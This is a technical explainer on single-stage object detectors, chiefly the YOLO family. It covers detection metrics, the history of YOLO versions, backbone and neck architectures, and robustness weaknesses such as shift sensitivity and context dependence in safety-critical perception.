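# Single-stage object detectors and the YOLO family: how they work, how they fail, and what it takes to trust them in safety-critical perception

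## What an object detector does and how single-stage detectors developed

Object detection is the task of finding and naming the objects in an image. A detector takes an image and outputs a list in which each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle defined by four numbers for position and size), a class such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detection is harder than image classification, which assigns one label to the whole image. A street scene might contain eleven people, two buses and a dog, and the number of objects is not given to the detector in advance.

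A single-stage detector produces the list in one pass through a neural network. The best-known examples are called YOLO, for "You Only Look Once", the name Joseph Redmon and three co-authors gave their detector in 2015. Cars, robots, drones and industrial machines now use such detectors, mostly because the detectors can keep up with live video on modest hardware. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though they are hardly neutral because they work for Ultralytics, the company that makes the current version.

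### Counting hits and misses

To score a detector, one compares its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes and classes that human annotators marked as correct. The usual yardstick for a single pair of boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Suppose an annotator's box around a pedestrian runs from 100 to 200 pixels across and from 100 to 300 down, an area of 20,000. The detector's box runs from 120 to 210 across and from 110 to 310 down, an area of 18,000. The boxes overlap in a region 80 pixels wide and 190 high, an area of 15,200. Their union is 20,000 + 18,000 − 15,200 = 22,800. The IoU is the overlap divided by the union, 15,200 / 22,800, or 0.67.

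Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on the threshold. The box counts as a correct detection at 0.50 but as two errors at 0.75. The box becomes a false alarm (a detection with no matching real object), and the pedestrian becomes a miss (a real object that goes undetected). Each real object can match only one box, so a second box on the same pedestrian is a false alarm however well it fits.

A small test set might contain ten pedestrians. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, the detector outputs eight boxes, six of which match a pedestrian. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 6/8 = 0.75. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 6/10 = 0.60. Lowering the cut-off to 0.2 might produce fifteen boxes with eight matches, for a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.80. Each cut-off gives one pair of precision and recall values, and plotting these pairs traces a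 curve. Average precision is roughly the area under that curve for one class at one IoU threshold.

The standard metric, mean average precision (mAP), averages this area over all classes. Researchers usually compare general-purpose detectors on COCO, an image dataset with 80 object classes, where mAP also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. They usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100. Many of the lost points come from boxes that sit on the right object but fit it loosely, so an mAP of 50 does not mean that the detector finds half the objects. All classes have equal weight, so "toaster" counts as much as "person".

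The cut-off matters most where a detection triggers a machine, and no single cut-off suits every machine, even with the same detector. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, a student survey by Roman, Sirjue and colleagues (2026), points out that boxes and scores feed into how a car estimates risk and responds. In automatic emergency braking, a miss can mean hitting a pedestrian at speed, while a false alarm means braking hard for no reason with another car close behind. A train cannot swerve and needs a long distance to stop, so detecting an obstacle on the track late is nearly as bad as missing it. A false alarm delays the train and perhaps makes some standing passengers fall. A drone that misses a person or a wire may fly into it, but one that keeps avoiding obstacles that aren't there drains its battery and may hit something real. On a press or a robot cell, a worker can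 lose a hand if the detector misses it. A false alarm there stops production for only a few minutes, but workers who tire of the stoppages may bypass the guard.

### From two stages to one

The accurate detectors of the years just before YOLO worked in two stages. They first proposed candidate regions, rectangles that might contain an object, and then classified and refined each one. R-CNN, which introduced this approach, ran a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, separately on each candidate, so one image took thousands of passes. Fast R-CNN ran the network once over the whole image and took each candidate's features from the shared result. Faster R-CNN then moved the search for candidates into the network too. Jocher and colleagues say Faster R-CNN balances speed and accuracy well but still takes considerable time to run.

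Redmon and his co-authors dropped the candidate regions. Their network divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and assigned each object to the cell containing its centre. Each cell predicted two boxes with confidence scores, but only one set of class probabilities. The network therefore produced 98 boxes for every image and could assign only one class per cell. If a small dog and a small child had their centres in the same cell, it could not label both correctly. Roman and colleagues list small objects, groups of objects and imprecise boxes as the weak points of this first version. The first two follow fairly directly from the grid.

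SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector, 2016) eased the problem by predicting from several feature maps. A feature map is a grid of numbers in which each cell describes one region of the image. Fine maps, which have many small cells, suit small objects, and coarse maps suit large ones. SSD was still weak on small objects, but nearly every later single-stage detector also predicts from several maps.

RetinaNet (2017) addressed a training problem caused by making predictions at every location in an image. YOLO26, for example, outputs 8,400 candidate predictions per image, according to Ultralytics. For an input of 640 × 640 pixels, that is one for each cell of three maps (80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20). In a photograph with ten pedestrians, the great majority of those cells contain only background. When the training error is summed over all cells, the easy background cells outweigh the few that contain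 objects. RetinaNet introduced focal loss, which reduces the penalty for examples the network already gets right, so that hard examples have the most influence on training.

Faster R-CNN first proposes candidate regions, then classifies each one and refines its box using features cropped to that region. A single-stage detector such as YOLO skips this second step, so it has to get both the class and the box right from the feature maps in one pass.

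Modern single-stage detectors have three parts. The backbone turns pixels into feature maps of decreasing resolution. The neck combines maps of different resolutions, so that each combined map holds both fine detail and wider context. The head, which is the last set of layers, outputs box coordinates and class scores. Hidayatullah and Tubagus (2026), in *YOLO26*, traced this layout through the source code of the current version of YOLO. Its backbone starts with two convolutional layers that each halve the resolution, its neck enlarges the coarse maps and joins them to finer ones, and its head predicts from three maps, one each for small, medium and large objects.

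### Eleven years of versions

Hidayatullah and Tubagus count fourteen numbered versions of YOLO, eleven of them since April 2020. The table adds YOLOX, which has no number but influenced later heads.

| Version | Year | Makers | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 2015 | Redmon and co-authors | One pass over the whole image; each grid cell predicts boxes |
| YOLOv2 | 2016 | Redmon and Farhadi | Anchor boxes: preset shapes that the head adjusts to fit an object |
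| YOLOv3 | 2018 | Redmon and Farhadi | Predictions at three resolutions; a deeper backbone |
| YOLOv4 | 2020 | Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao | A new backbone and neck, and a large collection of training tricks |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | Ultralytics | A version in the PyTorch programming library, easy to train on one's own images |
| YOLOX | 2021 | Megvii | No anchor boxes; separate branches for class and box |
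| YOLOv6 | 2022 | Meituan | An efficient backbone for industrial use |
| YOLOv7 | 2022 | Academia Sinica | Layers that merge after training, for speed |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | Ultralytics | Anchor-free head; one framework for detection, outlines and body pose |
| YOLOv9 | 2024 | Wang and co-authors | Extra gradient paths that help deep networks learn |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | Tsinghua University | A head that learns to output one box per object |
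| YOLO11 | 2024 | Ultralytics | Higher accuracy with fewer parameters |
| YOLOv12 | 2025 | Tian, Ye and Doermann | Attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image |
| YOLOv13 | 2025 | Lei and co-authors | A module that relates many image regions at once |
| YOLO26 | 2026 | Ultralytics | Optional one-box-per-object output; simpler box prediction; training signal for tiny objects |

Published chronologies don't always agree. For instance, Hidayatullah and Tubagus date YOLO11's release to July 2024, while its maker, Ultralytics, gives 27 September in *YOLO26 vs YOLO11*.

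Different groups release detectors under the YOLO name, which nobody controls, so the version numbers don't track the improvement of a single product. Redmon's part ended with YOLOv3, and after that any group with a new detector could take the next free number. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, released YOLOv6 in June 2022, and Academia Sinica in Taiwan released YOLOv7 in July. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 vs YOLOv7* lists Alexey Bochkovskiy and Chien-Yao Wang, who had also made YOLOv4, among YOLOv7's authors, so YOLOv7 descends more from YOLOv4 than from YOLOv6. Ultralytics has its own line, made up of YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11 and YOLO26. The groups also borrow ideas from each other in ways the numbers don't show. For example, YOLO26 takes its one-box-per-object training from Tsinghua's YOLOv10. The jump from 13 to 26 looks like a reference to the year, and Hidayatullah and Tubagus wonder what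 will happen if another group releases its own YOLO in 2026.

A higher YOLO version number doesn't necessarily mean a better choice. Ultralytics recommends YOLO11 for stable production work and suggests the later YOLOv12 mainly for benchmarking. One version name can also cover different networks. Requesting YOLOv5 in the current Ultralytics software loads revised weights named YOLOv5u, so test results for the old weights don't carry over. A test report should therefore identify the exact weights file and software release.

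YOLO designs have changed less than the pace of releases suggests. Hidayatullah and Tubagus say YOLO26 has the same three-part layout as YOLO11 and is an improvement on it rather than a "disruptive redesign". Weaknesses caused by this layout, such as trouble with objects smaller than a feature-map cell, are therefore likely to appear in several versions.

### Where the family stands

YOLO26, which Ultralytics released on 14 January 2026, comes in five sizes, from nano (n) to extra-large (x). The model has two heads. The default head outputs overlapping boxes and needs non-maximum suppression (NMS), a step that deletes duplicates. The other is a one-to-one head that doesn't need NMS. The figures below are from Ultralytics, for COCO images at 640 pixels.

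| Size | mAP with NMS | mAP, one-to-one head | T4 graphics card (ms) | Ordinary processor (ms) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 40.9 | 40.1 | 1.7 | 38.9 | 2.4 |
| s | 48.6 | 47.8 | 2.5 | 87.2 | 9.5 |
| m | 53.1 | 52.5 | 4.7 | 220.0 | 20.4 |
| l | 55.0 | 54.4 | 6.2 | 286.2 | 24.8 |
| x | 57.5 | 56.9 | 11.8 | 525.8 | 55.7 |

In their abstract, Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 mAP at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds. But Ultralytics timed the one-to-one head, which scores 40.1 to 56.9 mAP. The abstract therefore pairs that head's speed with the accuracy of the other head, which is only 0.6 to 0.8 points higher.

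The hardware makes a far larger difference. The extra-large model takes about 12 milliseconds on the T4, a data-centre graphics card, and over half a second on an ordinary processor. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 16 centimetres with the T4 and more than 7 metres with the ordinary processor. The nano model takes 39 milliseconds on the same processor, or about half a metre of travel, but its mAP is nearly 17 points lower than the extra-large model's.

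YOLO's main competitors are detection transformers, which use attention to predict a fixed-size set of objects directly and so need no NMS. DETR introduced the approach, and Baidu's RT-DETR made it fast enough for video. Current models include RF-DETR and DEIMv2. Jocher and colleagues report that YOLO26 matches or beats the best available trade-off between accuracy and speed, most clearly at the medium and larger sizes. They grant that transformers have narrowed the accuracy gap, but object that many depend on large pretrained backbones, unusual operations or fixed input sizes, which can make them harder to install on varied hardware. Roboflow, which develops RF-DETR, claims that its model is both faster and more accurate than YOLO26, but the post making this claim contains no RF-DETR scores. Both sides are promoting their own products, so it would be wise for a buyer to run both models on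 the target device.

Ultralytics' plans are better evidence for transformers. The company has previewed a successor, YOLO27, whose medium and large versions replace the usual dense prediction with a DETR-style transformer decoder. Only the nano and small versions keep a purely convolutional design. The switch suggests that the old approach no longer has a clear lead at the larger sizes.

YOLO27 is not out yet. Ultralytics presented new models at its event in Shenzhen on 13 September 2026, where Pourdad (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO Vision 2026*, had promised the next YOLO generation. After the event, Ultralytics still listed the new flagship as "Coming soon" on its roadmap. The preliminary COCO scores that Roboflow reproduces are 42.3 mAP for nano, 49.6 for small, 55.8 for medium and 60.4 for large. The new large model scores more than five points higher than YOLO26's large model, but it has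 72.3 million parameters against 24.8 million. Its gain over the extra-large YOLO26, which is closer in size, is 2.9 points. The preview times were measured on an RTX PRO 6000, a much newer graphics card than the T4, so they can't be compared with those in the T4 column.

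## The backbone: from pixels to feature maps

The neck and head receive only the backbone's three feature maps, not the original pixels, so they can't recover detail that the backbone has discarded.

### Convolution, stride and receptive field

A convolution computes each output number from a small patch of its input. With a 3 × 3 filter $w$ and an input $x$, it multiplies the nine values in the patch by nine learned weights and adds the results:

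$$y(i,j)=\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} w(a,b)\,x(i+a,\,j+b)$$

If every row of the filter holds the weights −1, 0, 1, the output is large where a dark area meets a bright one to its right, and zero where brightness is uniform. The same weights apply at every position. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and a layer applies many filters, each of which produces one channel of the next map. A nonlinear function follows each convolution, because otherwise a stack of convolutions would amount to one linear filter. YOLO26 uses SiLU, a smooth nonlinear function.

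A convolution keeps the resolution of its input if its filter moves one cell at a time, and halves it in each direction if the filter moves two. YOLO26's backbone has five convolutions that halve the resolution, and it passes the outputs of its last three stages to the neck. The stride of a feature map is the number of image pixels between neighbouring cells. The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can influence it, and each 3 × 3 convolution widens this field by twice the stride of its input map.

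| Halving step | Map size (cells) | Stride (pixels) | Receptive field from these five layers alone (pixels) | Goes to the neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 × 320 | 2 | 3 | no |
| 2 | 160 × 160 | 4 | 7 | no |
| 3 | 80 × 80 | 8 | 15 | yes |
| 4 | 40 × 40 | 16 | 31 | yes |
| 5 | 20 × 20 | 32 | 63 | yes |

The blocks between these layers widen the receptive field much further. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide spans five cells on the finest of the three maps and little more than one on the coarsest. In the nano model the coarsest map has 256 channels, so it holds 102,400 numbers, a twelfth of the 1,228,800 in the input image.

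Reducing resolution in stages saves computation and helps accuracy. When Tian, Ye and Doermann (2025), in *YOLOv12*, replaced the staged design of their nano model with a plain transformer, its mAP fell from 40.6 to 38.3. But a larger network doesn't necessarily make up for lost detail. Sapkota and Karkee (2026), in *Optimizing YOLO27, YOLO26, YOLO11, and YOLOv8 for Fine-Grained Small-Object Detection and Segmentation*, trained 30 models to find the parts of unripe apples among green leaves. Bigger models were not consistently better, and the best result came from a small YOLO11 with 960-pixel input.

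### Blocks for deep, fast networks

Training sends an error signal, the gradient, backwards from the head to the first layer. Each layer multiplies the signal by its own derivative, so over dozens of layers it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Darknet-53, the backbone of YOLOv3, used residual connections against this problem. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

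$$y = x + F(x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dx} = 1 + F'(x)$$

The 1 in the derivative lets the gradient bypass the block. Tian and colleagues ran a controlled test of this idea in YOLOv12. Without residual connections around the main blocks, the large and extra-large models failed to train. With the connections added and $F(x)$ multiplied by 0.1, the large model trained but the extra-large one did not. With a factor of 0.01, both trained, reaching 53.7 and 55.2 mAP respectively. The nano model trained without the connections and scored 0.3 points lower with them.

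YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 adopted cross-stage partial (CSP) blocks, which reduce computation. Many channels in a deep network carry similar information, so a CSP block processes only some of them, passes the rest along unchanged, and then joins the two groups. A 3 × 3 convolution from $c$ channels to $c$ channels takes $9c^2$ multiplications per cell. Halving 32 channels to 16 reduces this from 9,216 multiplications to 2,304.

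YOLOv7's ELAN block passes some of the channels through several modules in a row and concatenates the outputs of all the modules, which gives the gradient both short and long paths through the block. GELAN, from YOLOv9, generalises this layout to allow different kinds of module inside the block. Tian and colleagues classify C3k2, the standard block of YOLO11 and YOLO26, as a case of GELAN.

*Toward a Deeper Understanding of YOLO26* (2026) traces the channel counts through one light C3k2 block. The block splits 32 channels into two groups of 16. Two convolutions reduce one group to 8 channels and then expand it back to 16. The block joins the result to both original groups, and a final convolution turns the 48 channels into 64. A heavier version nests two of these reduce-and-expand steps inside the block. YOLO26's backbone uses light blocks on the 160 × 160 and 80 × 80 maps, where each operation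 runs over thousands of cells, and heavy blocks on the two coarser maps.

The same study trained YOLO26n on COCO many times, changing one component at a time, and timed each version on an H100 graphics card. The table also covers two attention blocks and SPPF, a module that takes maximum values over neighbourhoods of several sizes on the coarsest map.

| Change to YOLO26n | mAP | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
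| None | 39.3 | 0.99 |
| ReLU, a simpler nonlinear function, instead of SiLU | 38.1 | 0.93 |
| Light C3k2 blocks throughout | 38.1 | 0.86 |
| Heavy C3k2 blocks throughout | 39.3 | 1.11 |
| No SPPF | 38.7 | 0.96 |
| No attention block after the backbone | 37.0 | 0.92 |
| Heavy C3k2 instead of the attention block at the end of the neck | 39.2 | 0.97 |

The mix of light and heavy blocks looks well chosen, because using heavy blocks everywhere adds 12% to the time without improving accuracy. Small differences deserve less trust, since the published settings list only one random seed and the study covers only the nano size. One variant, which removed a shortcut inside the attention block, matched the default's accuracy to four decimal places and also matched its speed. Two separately trained networks rarely agree that closely, so the change may never have taken effect.

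### What attention adds and costs

A convolution combines neighbouring cells, while attention can combine any two cells in a map. For each cell, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value. It compares the cell's query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

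Here $d$ is the length of each query. The cost grows with the square of the number of cells. A 20 × 20 map has 400 cells and 160,000 pairs, while an 80 × 80 map has nearly 41 million pairs. YOLO11 and YOLO26 therefore use attention only on the coarsest map and, in the block after the backbone, only on half the channels. (Hidayatullah and Tubagus count this block as part of the neck.)

Removing that block lowered mAP by 2.3 points, the largest loss in the table, and reduced the time by 7%. But the block also contains ordinary convolutions, so attention may not account for the whole loss. Replacing attention with a heavy convolutional block at the end of the neck changed mAP by only 0.1 points. Jocher and colleagues measured a gain of 0.2 points from one extra attention layer in the neck of the small model. They call the added latency negligible, though latency rose from 2.3 to 2.5 milliseconds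 in their measurements.

YOLOv12 relies on attention much more heavily. To limit the computation, it cuts a feature map into four strips and lets each cell attend only to cells in its own strip, which divides the number of cell pairs by four. On an ordinary desktop processor, the strips cut the nano model's time from 62.9 to 31.4 milliseconds and lower its accuracy by about 0.2 mAP points. Compared with YOLO11 at the same size, YOLOv12 gains 0.4 to 1.2 points and takes 3 to 9% longer on a T4. The T4 timings depend on FlashAttention, a method that avoids slow transfers to and from memory but works only on certain Nvidia graphics cards.

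On other hardware, attention may not run at all. In *No Attention, No Problem*, Karki, Ahmed and Jungeblut (2026) put nano models on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Its accelerator didn't support softmax or the matrix products that attention needs, so they substituted simpler operations. They also replaced SiLU with ReLU in all the models. On KITTI, a set of driving images, YOLO11n then lost 3 mAP points and YOLO26n lost 4, while YOLOv8n, which has no attention, lost nothing. The KITTI results suggest that replacing attention caused the losses, but on COCO, YOLOv8n lost more than either of the other two. These losses were measured before the models were converted to 8-bit numbers, which reduced accuracy further.

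YOLO27 is due to bring attention further into the backbone, but only in its largest model. According to Sapkota and Karkee, that model uses a transformer backbone called UltraViT, while the medium model has a transformer decoder but keeps a convolutional backbone.

### Small shifts in the image

If a slight camera turn shifts the whole image by one pixel, a detector's boxes should also shift by one pixel and otherwise stay the same. Convolutions that move one cell at a time have this property, called shift equivariance, except near the image border, but downsampling breaks it. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each non-overlapping pair gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, to 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, and the stripes are lost.

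This effect is a form of aliasing, in which samples too far apart misrepresent a fine pattern. The YOLO26 convolutions that skip every second position have the same weakness. On the model's coarsest map, an object returns to the same alignment with the grid only after moving a multiple of 32 pixels, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible alignments. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found that the accuracy of image classifiers peaks at shifts that match the pooling stride and dips between them.

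Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, measured the consequences for three detectors of that period. They placed each COCO image in a black frame at four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction. They then searched for the position of each image that gave the highest overall score, and separately for the one that gave the lowest. The scores below are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

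| Detector | Unshifted | Worst positions | Best positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (single-stage, anchor boxes) | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| CenterNet (single-stage, no anchor boxes) | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 |

In one example, a one-pixel shift changed the label of the same animal from elephant to cow. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, RetinaNet's score on a sample of 100 images ranged from 53.6 to 75.1. These are extremes, because the search used the ground truth to choose the worst or best position for every image. A moving camera would produce a mix of good and bad positions, with an average score close to the unshifted one, but the detector could still do badly on a particular pedestrian in a particular frame.

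There seems to be no published one-pixel test of a recent YOLO model. The closest evidence is from *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), which tested YOLO26m and four other detectors. When one object was moved within its scene, the five detectors kept a mean of 94% of their average precision on that object. But the test didn't shift the whole image, and software had to fill the hole the object left, so the result doesn't show how YOLO26 would respond to a one-pixel camera movement. A buyer could test this cheaply by shifting recorded frames by 1 to 31 pixels and counting the detections that disappear.

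Training on shifted images helps mostly with images and shifts like those in the training set. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023), a detector trained without shifts worked well only over a small range of them, while one trained with large shifts worked over a wide range. Of the three detectors in Manfredi and Wang's test, only CenterNet was trained with random cropping, yet it had the largest spread.

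Zhang's remedy is to blur each feature map slightly before downsampling it. When Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors this way, the gap between best and worst mAP shrank from 2.2 to 1.4 points for RetinaNet and from 2.9 to 2.0 for Faster R-CNN. RetinaNet's ordinary mAP fell by 1.3 points, while Faster R-CNN's rose by 0.2. Running a detector on all four shifted copies and merging the boxes raised mAP by 0.2 to 1.0 points, but took four times as long.

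Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that blurring only partly prevents aliasing. The nonlinear function after each convolution can create new fine detail, which then aliases at the next downsampling step. In classifiers with blurring, a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the top class for images unlike those in the training set.

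Newer methods do better in classifiers. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses the image content to select which of the possible sampling grids to keep, so a shifted image leads to the same choice. This gives perfect consistency, but only for circular shifts, where pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. When a real camera moves, new pixels enter the image instead. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) also reports 100% consistency, but on datasets of very small images.

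Attention alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), an attention-based classifier's prediction stayed the same after only 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts. Redesigning the classifier to reduce aliasing raised this to 99.2% with no loss of accuracy. Detectors may benefit less, since they must also keep the boxes in the right place.

### Texture and surroundings

A backbone learns whatever patterns help during training, including texture as well as shape. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface texture of another. People mostly identified a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat, while the networks mostly classified it as an elephant. Training on pictures repainted in random artistic styles made the networks rely more on shape. The experiment tested classifiers,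 so it doesn't measure how strongly current YOLO models depend on texture.

Detectors also use an object's surroundings. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) by replacing part of a picture with a piece of another image. Manfredi and Wang report that detectors then sometimes missed or misclassified objects elsewhere in the picture.

*ContextShift* tests the same weakness in current detectors. For its main experiment, Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 COCO images that each contained one annotated object and replaced the background with another natural scene, filtered to exclude anything detectable. At a confidence cut-off of 0.25, YOLO26m's misses rose by 158.6%. If it had missed 5 objects in 100 before, it would now miss about 13. Yet it kept 93% of its average precision, the best result of the five detectors, so a buyer who looked only at that measure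 would overlook most of the decline in performance. Its false alarms fell by 47.8%, perhaps partly because the new scenes held so little to mistake for an object.

Lowering the confidence cut-off may not recover these objects, because they mostly didn't appear even as low-scoring boxes. The researchers conclude that the detectors often failed to form a usable candidate. Attention doesn't look like the main cause, because misses rose most, by 227.1%, in Faster R-CNN, which is mainly convolutional.

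One might expect a detector to do best in the most typical scenes. To check, the researchers scored how strongly each object class $o$ goes with each type of scene $c$, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,c)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(o,c)}{p(o)\,p(c)}}{-\ln p(o,c)}$$

Suppose horses and stables each appear in 10% of images. The score is 0 if they appear together in 1% of images, as chance would predict, and 0.54 if they appear together in 5%. Performance peaked at intermediate scores and fell towards both ends. The researchers suggest that unlikely scenes offer too little supporting context, while very typical scenes raise specific expectations that the object may not meet. Pasted objects can have unnatural edges, but the same pattern appeared in unaltered COCO photographs.

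Rotating an object within its original scene also reduced the five detectors' average precision on it to 57% of its original value and increased misses by 93.5% on average. Systems that must recognise a person lying on the ground may have the same problem.

Training on images with altered surroundings recovered part of the loss. Every model that Zlotnikov and colleagues trained this way beat the one trained on the original dataset alone, on both altered and ordinary images. Pretraining on more varied photographs might also help, but the evidence so far concerns only general accuracy. Jocher and colleagues first trained YOLO26 for 150 passes through Objects365, another large detection dataset. This raised the small model's score on COCO by 0.3 to 0.4 mAP points without increasing its running time.

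## The neck: combining coarse and fine features

YOLO26's 80 × 80 map comes from partway through the backbone, so each cell records edges and textures in about the right place but holds little information about what the object is. The 20 × 20 map comes from the end of the backbone. Its cells can respond to whole people or buses, but they lie 32 pixels apart, too coarse to place a small object well. The neck combines the maps to make up for both weaknesses.

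Earlier detectors often ran the network on several resized copies of the image, which could take four times as long. SSD avoided this by using several feature maps, but it left out the finest ones because their features were too primitive. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) showed that small objects need those fine maps.

### The feature pyramid network

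Their feature pyramid network (FPN) starts at the coarsest map and works towards the finer ones. With a ResNet-50 backbone and a 640 × 640 image, the last three backbone maps measure 80 × 80 × 512, 40 × 40 × 1,024 and 20 × 20 × 2,048, where the last number counts channels. A 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels within each cell, reduces the coarsest map to 256 channels. FPN then copies every cell into a 2 × 2 block, which gives a 40 × 40 × 256 map, and adds the backbone's own 40 × 40 map, also reduced to 256 channels. If $C_4$ is that backbone map and $M_5$ the reduced coarsest map, the step is:

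$$M_4=\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(C_4)+\mathrm{Up}(M_5),\qquad P_4=\mathrm{Conv}_{3\times3}(M_4)$$

The 3 × 3 convolution smooths the blocky pattern that the copying leaves. The same step then produces an 80 × 80 map and, in the original design, a 160 × 160 one.

Lin and colleagues tested the parts separately in a two-stage detector, giving every variant the same candidate regions.

| Variant | mAP, all objects | mAP, small objects |
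|---|---|---|
| Full FPN | 33.9 | 17.8 |
| No path from coarse to fine | 24.9 | 10.9 |
| No links from the backbone's finer maps | 31.3 | 13.3 |
| Finest combined map only | 33.4 | 17.3 |
| One backbone map at stride 16, no FPN | 31.9 | 15.7 |

Without the path from coarse to fine, the detector did worse on small objects than with a single stride-16 map, even though it still had the fine maps. Average recall on small objects fell from 44.9 to 35.1 when the detector searched for candidate regions on the finest combined map alone instead of the full pyramid. Detection using only that map was almost as good as with the full pyramid when it was given candidate regions that the full pyramid had found.

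### A second path and weighted fusion

In *Path Aggregation Network for Instance Segmentation*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2018) added a path in the opposite direction, from fine to coarse. Information about edges helps to place a box accurately, but in a deep backbone it passes through more than 100 layers before it reaches the coarsest map. The added path in their network, PANet, has fewer than ten layers. It starts from FPN's finest map, halves the resolution with a 3 × 3 convolution, adds FPN's map of that size, and applies another 3 × 3 convolution. It repeats these steps up to the coarsest map.

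The new path mainly helps large objects. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, it raised mAP on large objects from 47.1 to 49.4 but lowered it on small ones from 24.2 to 23.3. In another, where the detector also pooled features from all levels, large objects gained 0.9 points and small ones 0.3. This is largely because PANet's finest output is FPN's finest map and receives nothing from the second path.

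FPN and PANet add their inputs with equal weight. Tan, Pang and Le (2019), in *EfficientDet*, let the network learn a weight $w_i \geq 0$ for each input map $I_i$:

$$O=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\epsilon+\sum_j w_j}\,I_i, \qquad \epsilon = 0.0001$$

With weights of 3 and 1, the output is three quarters of the first map and one quarter of the second. The weights stay fixed after training, so they can't adapt to a dark or blurred image. The full design, BiFPN, also removes steps that have only one input, links each backbone map directly to the output of the same size, and repeats the two-way pass several times. This repetition lets information from the fine-to-coarse path reach the finest map.

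Replacing FPN with BiFPN raised mAP from 40.3 to 44.4 in one of Tan and colleagues' experiments. The gain was about half as large in a fairer test that repeated every design and used the same lightweight convolutions in each. FPN scored 42.3, FPN with PANet's second path 44.1, BiFPN without learned weights 43.9, and BiFPN with them 44.4. Most of the gain therefore came from passing features in both directions, while the learned weights added about half a point. BiFPN's clearer advantage is that it needed about a third less computation than the repeated FPN.

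### The neck in current YOLO models

YOLO26 first widens the context on its coarsest map with SPPF, short for "spatial pyramid pooling – fast". In the nano model, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces this map from 20 × 20 × 256 to 20 × 20 × 128. SPPF then applies max pooling three times in a row, each time replacing every value with the maximum in the surrounding 5 × 5 cells. Each round widens the neighbourhood by four cells, so the three results cover areas 5, 9 and 13 cells across. At stride 32, 13 cells span 416 pixels. SPPF joins the three results to the reduced map, giving 512 channels, and a final convolution reduces these to 256. According to Ultralytics, the chain gives the same output as the older module, which pooled at the three sizes separately, and runs more than twice as fast.

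YOLO26 also adds a shortcut around SPPF. Hidayatullah and Tubagus say the shortcut improves information flow, but in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of YOLO26* the nano model scored 0.1 points higher without it, a difference too small to mean much.

After an attention block, the neck follows PANet's two paths but concatenates maps instead of adding them. The next convolution can then weight every channel separately, which has much the same effect as BiFPN's learned weights. The table gives the sizes for the nano model and a 640 × 640 image.

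| Step | After joining | After the C3k2 block | Goes to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the 20 × 20 map, join the backbone's 40 × 40 map | 40 × 40 × 384 | 40 × 40 × 128 | no |
| Enlarge again, join the backbone's 80 × 80 map | 80 × 80 × 256 | 80 × 80 × 64 | yes, for small objects |
| Halve the resolution, join the 40 × 40 map from the first step | 40 × 40 × 192 | 40 × 40 × 128 | yes, for medium objects |
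| Halve again, join the original 20 × 20 map | 20 × 20 × 384 | 20 × 20 × 256 | yes, for large objects |

*Toward a Deeper Understanding of YOLO26* replaced the neck's joins with layers that don't combine features. This lowered mAP from 39.3 to 37.4 and made the model only 0.02 milliseconds faster.

YOLO26's neck adds an attention layer to YOLO11's design, in the last C3k2 block after the usual two convolutions. The 80 × 80 map has already gone to the head by that point, so at run time the layer can only affect predictions for large objects. It may still influence the other maps indirectly during training, but it probably won't help much with detecting distant pedestrians.

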